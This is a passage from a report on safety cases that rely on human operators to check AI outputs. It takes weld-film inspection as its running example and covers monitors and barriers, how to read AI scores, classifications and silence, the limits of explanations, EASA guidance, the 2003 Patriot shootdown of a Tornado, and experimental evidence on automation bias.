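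- **Net benefit**: the AI could cause a hazard, but its use prevents or reduces more significant risks, so that the overall risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

A single safety case can use different claims for different hazards. Adelard states these claims for AI in general, and they lead to quite different designs when applied to weld inspection.

Failure is tolerable if the AI only decides the order in which radiographers read the films and they read every film with full attention. If the AI misses a crack, a radiographer reads that film a few days later, which does no harm as long as the pipe stays out of service until then. Failure may also be tolerable on a pipe whose leak would endanger nobody. It is not tolerable under the weld proposal from ONR's second sandbox, where most cleared films go unread. Even where failure is tolerable, the organisation still has to show that the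 AI is better than the conventional alternatives, because putting the films in random order could be just as harmless.

Protection by other components covers the flagged films fairly well, since a radiographer reads each one and can correct a false alarm. For cleared films outside the radiographer's periodic sample, the case would have to rely on something else, such as a leak detector, and accept that a missed crack may grow into a leak before anything responds. Where the case relies on a person, Adelard requires that the operator be able to recognise when to step in and then succeed in reaching a safe state.

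The claim of net benefit depends heavily on what the AI is compared with. Suppose 100 of a plant's welds have serious cracks, and its radiographers have time to read only half of the weld films. If they find 90% of the cracks on those films, they catch 45 and leave 55 in service. An AI reads every film and finds 80% of the cracks, and the radiographers confirm all of these, which leaves 20 in service. The plant is safer with the AI, even though the AI is less likely than a radiographer to find a crack on any given film. But if the plant hired enough radiographers to read every film, they would leave only 10 in service. On these figures, the organisation can justify the AI only if the cost of hiring them would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

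Adelard describes another arrangement that makes net benefit easier to argue. The operator decides as before, the AI raises an alert if it disagrees, and the operator has the final word. In weld inspection, the plant would gain if the AI caught a crack the radiographer had overlooked, and would be no worse off than without the AI if it missed one. This works only if radiographers keep reading as carefully as before. Adelard warns that they may come to rely on the AI to find their mistakes, and that the organisation may then trust it enough to automate the task and let the radiographers' skills fade. The arrangement also saves no reading time, which is often why a plant wants an AI.

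### Why the check tends to fall to a person

Under the order of preference, automatic equipment should monitor an AI wherever practicable, but Adelard explains why it often is not. Organisations use AI for tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising a crack in a grainy image, because nobody can write rules that give the right answer every time. If a conventional program could judge every image correctly, the plant would install it instead of the AI. So for most tasks that justify an AI, no conventional monitor can check every output, and there is unlikely to be a conventional backup that could take over when the AI fails. A person usually has to check the outputs and act as the backup.

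This argument is sound, but it rules out only a monitor that can work out the right answer in every case. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. For example, an AI might propose thousands of layouts for a pipe, and a conventional stress calculation could reject the unsafe ones. Adelard thinks AI may be justifiable in such work even if most of its proposals are bad, provided that the evaluation can identify the good one.

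Crack detection fits this pattern only in part. When the AI flags a crack, it also gives a location, so an inspector can test that spot by another method, such as ultrasound. When it reports no crack, the inspector has no particular spot to test and must inspect the whole weld again to check the result. Missed cracks, the more dangerous error, therefore take more work to catch than false alarms.

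The person may not be able to make the check either. Adelard points out that some wrong outputs look as plausible as correct ones. The lack of a conventional monitor explains why a safety case relies on a radiographer, but it isn't evidence that the radiographer will notice what the AI missed.

### What engineered measures can take over

Designers can still reduce what they ask of the person by limiting the AI's output to values that are all safe. For example, an AI that adjusts a cooling flow for efficiency can work between fixed limits if engineers have shown that every flow between them is acceptable. A conventional controller or a mechanical stop on the valve can enforce those limits without calculating the best setting. Limiting the output does not help when an AI checks for cracks, because the only outputs are "flagged" and "cleared", and "cleared" is dangerous whenever it is wrong.

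Another way is to confine the AI to an operating envelope, a set of conditions in which it is both safe and effective, and to monitor whether it stays there. Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor, according to what they watch:

- **Environment monitors** watch the inputs. In weld inspection, conventional software could reject films that are too dark or that come from a type of weld absent from the AI's tests, and so relieve the radiographer of part of that work.
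- **Health monitors** watch the AI's internal state, often through a confidence score. Adelard says that nobody should read such a score as a probability or base a reliability calculation on it.
- **Behaviour monitors** watch the outputs for values outside known limits. A sudden fall in the share of flagged films could prompt an investigation, although it would not identify the film with the missed crack.

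A tight envelope is easier to monitor but makes the AI less useful, because people have to read every film that isn't very similar to those in its tests. A loose envelope covers more films, but its limits are harder to define. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on current methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data, because the detectors depend on that data too.

Designers can also leave conventional protection running in parallel. The main strength of a leak detector is that it responds to a leak whatever the cause, so it does not depend on the AI having read a film correctly. A parallel system can make the AI's failures tolerable if the plant can withstand the harm that occurs before the system responds. A second AI could examine the same film, but two models trained on similar data may miss the same cracks, so the organisation would have to show that their failures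 are sufficiently independent.

In the weld example, these measures leave the radiographer with only part of the original task, though perhaps the hardest part. Equipment can reject poor films and respond to leaks, but the radiographer still has to decide whether a good-quality film of a familiar type of weld shows a faint crack that the AI did not flag.

### People and AI as barriers in Norwegian petroleum

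The Norwegian oil and gas industry puts less weight on ranking safeguards and more on how they work together. Norwegian law requires companies to establish and maintain safety barriers, which prevent accidents or keep them from getting worse. Engineers often draw these barriers in a bow-tie diagram, with an event such as a gas leak at the central knot, the barriers that prevent it on the left, and those that limit its consequences on the right.

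*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by three specialists at the energy company Equinor, fits AI into this scheme. A barrier typically combines technical and operational elements. Technical elements are engineered systems or design features that prevent, detect, control or mitigate a hazardous event. Operational elements are safety-critical tasks that operators carry out, normally to help activate the technical elements. For a gas leak, the shutdown valve would be a technical element, and the control-room operator's decision to close it would be an operational element. The operator's task is therefore part of the barrier, and companies have to define it for each installation.

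An AI can then have one of three roles. It can be a technical element, for instance if it shuts down equipment automatically. It can influence how well technical elements perform, by monitoring them for signs of deterioration. Or it can influence how well operators perform their tasks, for example by diagnosing the plant's state when many alarms go off at once. In this last role, the operator's task is still the barrier element, and the AI may strengthen or weaken it.

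In the weld proposal, the AI supports a radiographer on flagged films, and the radiographer's reading is the operational element. On cleared films that nobody reads, the AI itself does the detecting, so it should count as a technical element and meet the standard for one. That standard includes being as independent as practicable of other barriers and able to withstand their failures.

Ringstad and colleagues also criticise existing approaches to AI risk for assuming that human oversight is feasible and relying too much on people as the last barrier. Their framework does not test that assumption, and they say it still needs practical tools and methods. But if a safety case counts a person's check as a barrier element, the framework requires the company to describe the task for the particular installation and consider what could weaken the check, including poor training, unclear responsibilities,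 and too much or too little trust in the AI.

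## What the operator must understand to use an AI output safely

An AI reads a weld film and returns "no defect". One inspector takes this to mean that the metal is sound and signs the record. Another knows that the developers trained the AI on thin pipe and sees that this pipe is thick, so she reads the film herself. Both inspectors have met a requirement to "review the AI's result", but only the second could find a crack that the AI cannot recognise.

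A safety case that relies on an operator therefore has to specify how the operator should interpret the output and what to do with it. ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), a guide for its inspectors, counts "intelligent decision aids" as part of the user interface, alongside alarms and displays. The interface should give operators enough unambiguous information to know the state of the plant, and should help them diagnose deviations. Whether an AI output is unambiguous depends partly on its form, because scores, classifications, recommendations and the absence of an output can each be misread in a different way.

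### Scores

Many AI systems attach a number to each result, such as 0.95 next to "crack". Most people would read this as a 95% chance that the weld is cracked. Adelard warns against that reading, and the warning makes sense because the number describes the model's behaviour and is not a measurement of the weld. Developers can train the model to output a confidence value with its answer, calculate one from the strength of the output signal, or measure how stable the answer is across similar inputs.

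An image classifier commonly produces a raw number for each class, then uses a formula to turn these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With two classes whose raw numbers are *a* and *b*, the share of the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b). If a film of a weld gets 4 for "crack" and 1 for "sound", the share for "crack" is about 0.95. The formula gives the same share whenever the raw number for "crack" is 3 higher, even if the model's training data included no welds of that type. Because the two shares must add up to 1, the formula cannot give any share to "neither".

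An organisation can check a score by collecting films that scored about 0.9, cutting the welds open and counting the cracks. But the result holds only for a similar mix of welds. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 cracked welds and 1,000 sound ones, and that 90 of the cracked welds and 10 of the sound ones score 0.9. Then 90% of the test welds with that score are cracked. Now suppose a plant has 10,000 welds, 100 of them cracked. At the same rates, 9 cracked welds and 99 sound ones will score 0.9, so only about 8% of the welds with that score are cracked, because cracks are much rarer in the plant than in the test set.

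Reading the score as a probability would lead this plant to order needless repairs. A low score on an unfamiliar film is more dangerous because it can falsely reassure inspectors. To prevent both errors, the procedure can tie actions to ranges of scores, for example "read by hand every film that scores 0.3 or more", with the limit set by trials on welds like the plant's. It should also forbid copying the score into a risk calculation. A designer could hide the number, but inspectors would lose a useful guide to which films to read first.

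### Classifications

An AI often classifies an image by comparing a score with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.3, films that score 0.29 and 0.01 are both labelled "no defect", and the inspector cannot tell which one nearly reached the cut-off. The inspector can make a larger mistake by reading the label as a description of the weld, when the AI has only classified an image.

| Why the AI returned "no defect" | Condition of the weld | What the inspector should do |
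|---|---|---|
| The film shows no flaw of the kinds and sizes the AI can detect | Probably sound | Rely on the result as far as trials support it |
| The film shows a flaw unlike those in the training data | Defective | Read the film without the AI |
| The film is too dark or blurred to show a flaw | Unknown | Repeat the exposure |

Even in the most favourable case, an AI output of "no defect" does not guarantee that the metal is sound. A radiograph shows a crack well only if the crack lies roughly in line with the X-ray beam. A tight crack across the beam hardly changes the thickness of metal the rays pass through, so it may leave no visible mark for an AI or an inspector to find. The size of the defect also matters. Adelard expects requirements for an AI component to specify the inputs it must handle and the acceptable performance, which may be higher for large defects than for small ones.

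The remedy is to split the label into separate outputs, such as "no listed flaw found", "weld outside tested range" and "film unreadable", each with its own action. Radiographers already check for unreadable film by placing a gauge with thin wires of known thickness on the weld before the exposure. If the required wire does not show on the film, the film is not good enough. An environment monitor can detect a weld outside the tested range by comparing the pipe's material, thickness and joint type in the plant records with those of the welds in the trials. But neither check will catch an unfamiliar flaw when the weld is within the tested range and the film is readable.

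### Recommendations

An AI's recommendation is at most the best action for the goals and data that its developers gave it, though an operator may take it for the best action all things considered. If an AI recommends waiting four years to inspect a weld again, the recommendation depends on an assumed rate of crack growth. An engineer who knows that the pipe will run hotter from next year has a reason to reject the recommendation, but only if the assumption is visible.

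*Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) describes similar cases in power grids, railways and air traffic management, drawn from a workshop with the organisations that run them. On the railways, an AI might propose a new timetable after a breakdown, and staff would check it against priorities and context that the AI lacks. Power grid engineers currently search by hand for ways to relieve an overloaded line and verify them by simulation. The paper sets out use cases and research needs but does not test whether people make these checks well.

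It also describes the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. Every decision has one, but a screen can easily fail to show it. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself at 14:20 and shifting generation to other power stations takes 12 minutes, so the operator must start by 14:08. If at 14:10 the screen still displays the recommendation to shift generation, an operator who follows it will act too late, and may also miss a 3-minute switching action that would have worked if started by 14:17.

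An AI recommendation should come with the goal it serves, the assumptions and data behind it, and the deadline for deciding. The procedure also needs a default action, such as reducing the load or stopping the work, for when the operator cannot verify the recommendation in time.

### Silence

An AI may raise no alert because it has stopped running or because nobody set it to report the problem that occurred. An operator who naturally takes the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong may therefore be mistaken.

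*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models leave out hazards that they can otherwise report. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios in text, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the four models tested reported the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8% of the scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models ever reported the second finding.

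The complete omission under the strictest instruction is unsurprising, since the models did as Shin told them. The result for the ordinary work-up request is more worrying, because a doctor making it would still want to know about the collapsed lung. Shin found a similar effect with images. GPT-4o mentioned a yellow star pasted onto a chest image nearly every time he asked it to describe everything, but never when he asked it to count ribs. The study is a preprint by one author who used language models to score the answers, and GPT-4o is now an old model. One flagship model among the seven he tested kept reporting safety findings despite the narrow task, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

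A classifier for weld films has a more rigid version of the same limitation, since it can return only the classes its developers gave it. The AI in the weld proposal from ONR's second sandbox would look for pores, wormholes and lack of fusion. If those are the only defects it looks for, a clear result is no evidence that the weld is free of cracks.

The operator can use the AI's silence only if the system confirms that it examined each item, for example by showing "212 of 212 films read" and the time of the last one. The operator also needs a list of the flaws the AI covers, and the procedure has to assign the remaining flaws to someone. Shin tried a second AI process that reviewed each case with an open-ended instruction, and it restored every omitted finding in 24 scenarios. Before using such a reviewer, an organisation would need a much larger trial that also counts false alarms.

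### From a suspicion to a correction

An operator who reads outputs correctly will still see some wrong ones. Adelard divides error handling into stages, from a vague concern to a changed system. The table applies these stages to a case where the AI has cleared a film that shows a crack.

| Stage | What happens | Information needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem detection | A radiographer suspects that something is wrong | The film, and experience of what the AI usually flags | To doubt the AI without proof |
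| Problem indication | The radiographer tells someone who can investigate | Whom to tell, and which film | To raise a concern without a supervisor's consent |
| Error detection | Someone establishes that the AI's result is wrong | A second reading or an ultrasonic test | To order another examination |
| Error indication | That person reports the error to someone who can act on it | The film, the AI's result and the correct result | To reach the people responsible for the AI |
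| Explanation and investigation | Engineers look for the location and cause of the error | Logs, software version and training data | To obtain the developer's records |
| Control | The plant prevents further harm | Which other films the error may affect | To hold welds and suspend the AI |
| Correction | The developer changes the system so that the error does not recur | Test results for the changed system | To alter and re-approve the AI |

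The radiographer can take part in the early stages and, with the right authority, in control. Explanation and correction usually need people with access to the AI's internals, and correction can be slow. To correct an AI, developers have to change its data or its learning method, and Adelard considers the effects of such changes impossible to predict for all but the simplest models. A change that lets the AI find this crack may cause it to miss others, so the developers have to repeat all the tests. In the meantime, perhaps for months, the plant depends on control, so radiographers have to read every film of the affected kind by hand. The operating organisation should know beforehand whether it has enough radiographers to do this.

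Operators should be able to control an error before anyone has explained it. Adelard notes that the person who detects an error often does not know its cause, and that control can stop the harm while the error remains in the system. A procedure should therefore not require a radiographer to prove the AI wrong before holding a weld. Adelard also wants operators to challenge the system when they feel it necessary, even if the investigation finds no fault. Managers who count every such challenge as lost time will discourage operators from raising more.

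The screen and the records have to support this work. Adelard asks for logs of recent results that users can trace back to the data, and for ways to edit parameters or return to an earlier trusted state. The radiographer should therefore be able to call up the original film, the version of the AI that read it, and its results on similar films, preferably without leaving the inspection screen.

All of this depends on the operator first suspecting an error, and some errors give no reason for suspicion. Adelard compares unwanted AI behaviours to diseases, with causes and symptoms, and warns that some have no observable symptoms, such as a wrong but highly plausible output. When the AI clears a film with a faint crack, the result looks exactly like the hundreds of correct clearances before it.

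"Correct the AI when it is wrong" is therefore a poor requirement, because it applies only once the operator has noticed the error. The procedure needs checks that happen whether or not anyone suspects an error. Radiographers can read a random sample of the cleared films, supervisors can insert films with known flaws, and analysts can look for trends in the results, as Adelard suggests for detecting bias. Sampling may find the film with the missed crack. The other two methods can show that the AI or the inspection team has got worse, but somebody must then recheck the cleared films.

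### Whether explanations help

An obvious response to these difficulties is to have the AI explain its results. If a radiographer could see why the AI cleared a film, a bad reason might alert them to an error that otherwise shows no sign.

Adelard gives an example of an error that an explanation might expose. A model trained to find anomalies in medical X-rays might learn to recognise the hospital name printed on the image, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital. It could still do very well in tests on images from the same hospitals. A display that highlights the parts of the image with the most influence on the result could show the printed name lit up and the lungs dark, and a doctor would see at once that something was wrong. Mussi and colleagues argue more broadly that, as automation takes over more mental work, people need transparent AI that helps them understand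 its outputs, learn from them and assess its limits.

In Adelard's view, current AI cannot yet give a meaningful explanation of why it produced a particular output, and research on explaining complex models is at an early stage. It makes an exception for simpler models such as decision trees, in which a person can follow each step from input to result, though these may perform less well. A language model can always write reasons for its output, but those reasons are another output of the same model and may also be plausible but wrong.

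Explanations can also do harm. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023), a literature review, lists overestimating explanations among the ways people come to rely on AI too much. A radiographer who sees a neat coloured patch over a suspected flaw may trust the result more, even if the patch has little to do with how the model reached its answer. The review also found that researchers mostly measure human-AI interaction through what users report, such as their trust and attitudes. Even if users report that an explanation helped them, they may not have caught more errors.

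Much of the disagreement comes from using "explanation" to mean both an account of what happened inside the model and evidence about the case. An account of the model may satisfy an engineer investigating a failure, but a radiographer can rarely check it. The radiographer can check evidence about the case, such as the position of a suspected crack, by testing that spot, even if nobody knows why the model marked it. When the model clears a film, it marks no spot to test, so this kind of evidence does little to expose missed cracks.

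An organisation that wants credit for explanations as a safety measure can test them by giving two groups of radiographers the same set of the AI's real errors, one group with explanations and one without, and counting how many errors each group catches. Without such a trial, it has no grounds for claiming that credit.

### What EASA asks of explanations in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI that advises flight crews and air traffic controllers. It calls systems Level 1 if they support a person's analysis or decisions, and Level 2 if they also make decisions or act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement in real time.

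In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks that users get enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. How much the system explains should depend on the safety stakes and the situation of use. A controller with half a minute to separate two aircraft may need the predicted point of conflict and a warning that one radar track is unreliable, while an investigator the next day may need the full log.

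EASA's concept paper of March 2024, the last issue that is not a draft, describes an explanation for operational use as understandable, reliable and relevant information on how the AI produced its result, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. It also sets the objective that the user receive an indication of how reliable the output is, based on measurement or an estimate of uncertainty. A raw confidence value would be a weak way to meet that objective, for the reasons Adelard gives, but a notice that the aircraft has left the conditions in which engineers tested the AI would give the crew information they can act on.

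EASA does not treat explanation as sufficient. Its 2026 paper says that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough either, and calls for a workable human role, with training, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover from its failures. It suggests that authorities ask applicants what the system should not be used for and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. For AI tools used by approved organisations, EASA would relax its demands if someone fully and independently verifies the output. An explanation from the same AI could hardly count as independent, so the verifier needs another source of information.

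EASA is still developing these rules. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, scheduled to run for three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025). EASA (2026) then released a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further AI techniques, with comments due by 12 August 2026.

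### The loss of an RAF Tornado in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies objects that its radar detects. It predates modern AI and follows rules that engineers wrote. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Board of Inquiry's findings in May 2004.

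The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight towards them. The computer had classified the aircraft this way because its flight path met criteria broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The symbol meant only that an object was moving as such a missile might, but the crew took it to mean that a missile was attacking them. The Board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

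The crew did check for a friendly aircraft with the battery's identification equipment, which transmits a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. They received no reply, which could mean either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. The battery also had no codes loaded for one of the two identification modes in use, so it could send signals only in the other.

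The crew had about one minute to decide. The Board believed that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, and the screen did not show how long they could safely wait. A wider picture of the air traffic might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft, but much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery.

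The Board found that the Patriot crew were fully trained, but in a system that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the Patriot. It also found that the rules for engaging anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005, describing the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but most aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait were friendly. The Tornado crew's inquiry found that the battery's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and paid too little attention to false alarms.

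## How often people catch errors in AI advice

Researchers can test the claim that an inspector will catch an AI's errors by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. They have done so since the 1990s, first with aircraft automation and more recently with medical AI. Direct evidence from nuclear work is scarce, so anyone writing a safety case for weld inspection has to rely mostly on studies of pilots and doctors.

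Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to treat the lack of a warning as reassurance, instead of checking for oneself. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes the two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the AI marks a scratch on the film as a crack and the inspector orders a needless repair. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no advice came, as when the AI leaves a crack unmarked and the inspector passes the weld. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, older automation in aviation and monitoring tasks led people to make both kinds of error.

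Omission is the greater danger in weld inspection, but most recent experiments test commission.

### Flight simulators and mammograms

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed a response. The aid was highly reliable, but it failed to announce a few events and gave wrong instructions for a few others. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, compared with about 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the gauges were always correct.

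The students had little training and nothing at stake, but professional pilots made similar errors. Stein describes simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not. An operating organisation therefore needs more than its inspectors' word to show that they will overrule an AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar test that Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran with 27 radiologists. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested grade, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For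 the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These results are among the worst in the literature and need some care to interpret. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which would be a very poor rate for a product in use. Both figures also come from readings made with a suggestion on the screen, so the gap between them reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

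A 2004 study of omission by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues is closer to the weld example. They gave 20 mammogram readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer, along with marks from detection software. They chose cases so that the software had failed on an unusually large share of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without marks. The readers with the software found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had not marked correctly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites this work as evidence that wrong prompts make readers miss cancers they would find unaided.

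These experiments don't show whether people do better with the AI overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied that question in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between options. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes recent trials with a similar result, in which physicians using GPT-4 did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

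For a safety case, this average can mislead in either direction. A radiographer who often overrules a good AI may lower the overall detection rate but still catch the one error that would have caused a leak. Researchers have to look at the cases where the AI is wrong and count how often people catch the error.

### Professionals and an AI's own mistakes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Two studies from 2026 used the AI's own mistakes.

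*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 written questions alone, then saw the answer of an AI that looks up medical texts and cites them. The physician judged whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about one time in eight on the questions that three physicians rated.

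The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer. When physicians thought that at least one cited source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions. When they saw no support, they kept it in 23 of 25. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so the citations may have persuaded the physicians, or physicians who already had doubts may have been more likely to see support in them.

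*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI had a much lower error rate. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. The AI was wrong in 120 pairs (about 2%), and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI, so only 12 were new errors.

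The AI therefore rarely misled the pathologists, but they caught few of its errors, apparently because the cases it got wrong were hard for them too, as a badly exposed weld film would be for a radiographer. Pathologists working alone got at most 39 of the 120 readings right, and 12 of those went wrong with the AI. That is at least 31%, close to the figure for the dermatology physicians. The two figures may be close partly by chance. If all eight pathologists saw the same outputs, the 120 readings come from only 15 cases. Some of the 12 changes may also reflect ordinary variation between two readings weeks apart.

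Rates in other studies look much more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In 29 others, correct advice led an expert to correct a wrong judgement. Stein gives a range of 6% to 11% for similar reversals in earlier clinical studies.

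The figures differ mostly because the researchers divided by different totals. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Counted that way, the dermatology physicians abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%, but they did so in 35% of the cases where it could happen. An organisation that relies on a person to catch the AI's errors needs to know the share of all wrong outputs that get past that person, which was 93 of 120, or 78%, in the lung trial. Using 7% instead in a risk calculation would make the check look far more effective than it is.

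People can also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. A radiographer who dismisses a correct flag leaves a crack in service, as does one who accepts a wrong clearance. A measure that makes radiographers more sceptical therefore has to be judged on both errors.

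### Paper, screen and AI guidance in a control room

In the medical studies, doctors made single judgements about cases that did not change while they were thinking. In a control room, the state of the plant keeps changing, and the operator has to choose the right procedure and then carry it out. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25.

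The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms. The second had paper procedures and alarms sorted by priority. The third had sorted alarms and read the procedures on a screen. The fourth had everything the third had, plus an AI that detected faults early, described their possible consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps. Everyone dealt with the same three faults, the last of which set off a flood of alarms. The table lists the main statistically significant differences, based on data from 87 participants.

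| Change | Tank pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Reactor cooling control fails, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unsorted to sorted alarms | Fewer alarms, and operators acknowledged more of them | None | Fewer operators let the reactor overheat, but their settings were less accurate |
| From paper to screen procedures | Operators finished correcting the fault sooner | Fewer poor performances, but also fewer of the very best | Operators acknowledged fewer alarms |
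| From screen procedures to screen procedures with AI | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, milder consequences | Operators acknowledged more alarms |

Moving the procedures from paper to a screen made little difference. The AI helped considerably with the two simpler faults, mainly by saving operators time. It had almost no measurable effect in the alarm flood, where operators arguably needed help most. The share of operators who failed to control the fault did not differ significantly between the screen and AI groups in any scenario, but each group had 21 people, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

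Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, examined 47 participants from the same project and found a less favourable result. Operators with the AI acted faster and more accurately, but those without it scored higher on overall performance. The plant recovered almost equally well in both groups. Abbas and colleagues averaged each person's results over all three faults, while the 2025 analysis kept the faults separate, which may partly explain why the results conflict. Operators with the AI also scored lower on situational awareness, or knowing what the plant is doing and what it will do next. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures.

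These experiments cannot show whether operators catch wrong advice, because they included none. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as the operator's error. The lower awareness is still a concern, because an operator who knows less about the plant has less to check a wrong suggestion against.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) also describes what went wrong as people worked. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps while using it. Others tried to follow the AI and the screen procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them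 did. A safety case that assumed operators would follow that instruction would have been wrong about every operator in the experiment.

### What reduces the errors

In the studies of dermatology and tumour cells, some participants gave up correct judgements after seeing the AI's result, even though they had decided first, as is commonly suggested. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted an X-ray examination, then saw the AI's decision and a heat map of the image areas that influenced it. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. The study compared participants' accuracy before and after the advice, so it does not show how they would have done if the advice had come first.

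There is little evidence on whether it matters if people decide before or after seeing the AI's advice. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians used an AI for either a first or a second opinion, and both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians seldom switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. They were more susceptible when the AI's output came early and with little supporting material, so the effect of timing can't be separated from that of presentation. The best-supported benefit of deciding first may be that it leaves a record of the person's own judgement, which is needed to measure how often the AI changes it.

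Designers can also show when the AI is unsure. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people trust an AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their decisions more accurate. Their participants were online workers predicting strangers' incomes, a very different task from weld inspection. A more drastic option is for the AI to withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice, but clinicians missed more conditions. That could make it a poor choice for weld films, where a missed crack is much worse than a false alarm. Operators would need a firm instruction for films with no prediction, such as getting a full reading from a second radiographer.

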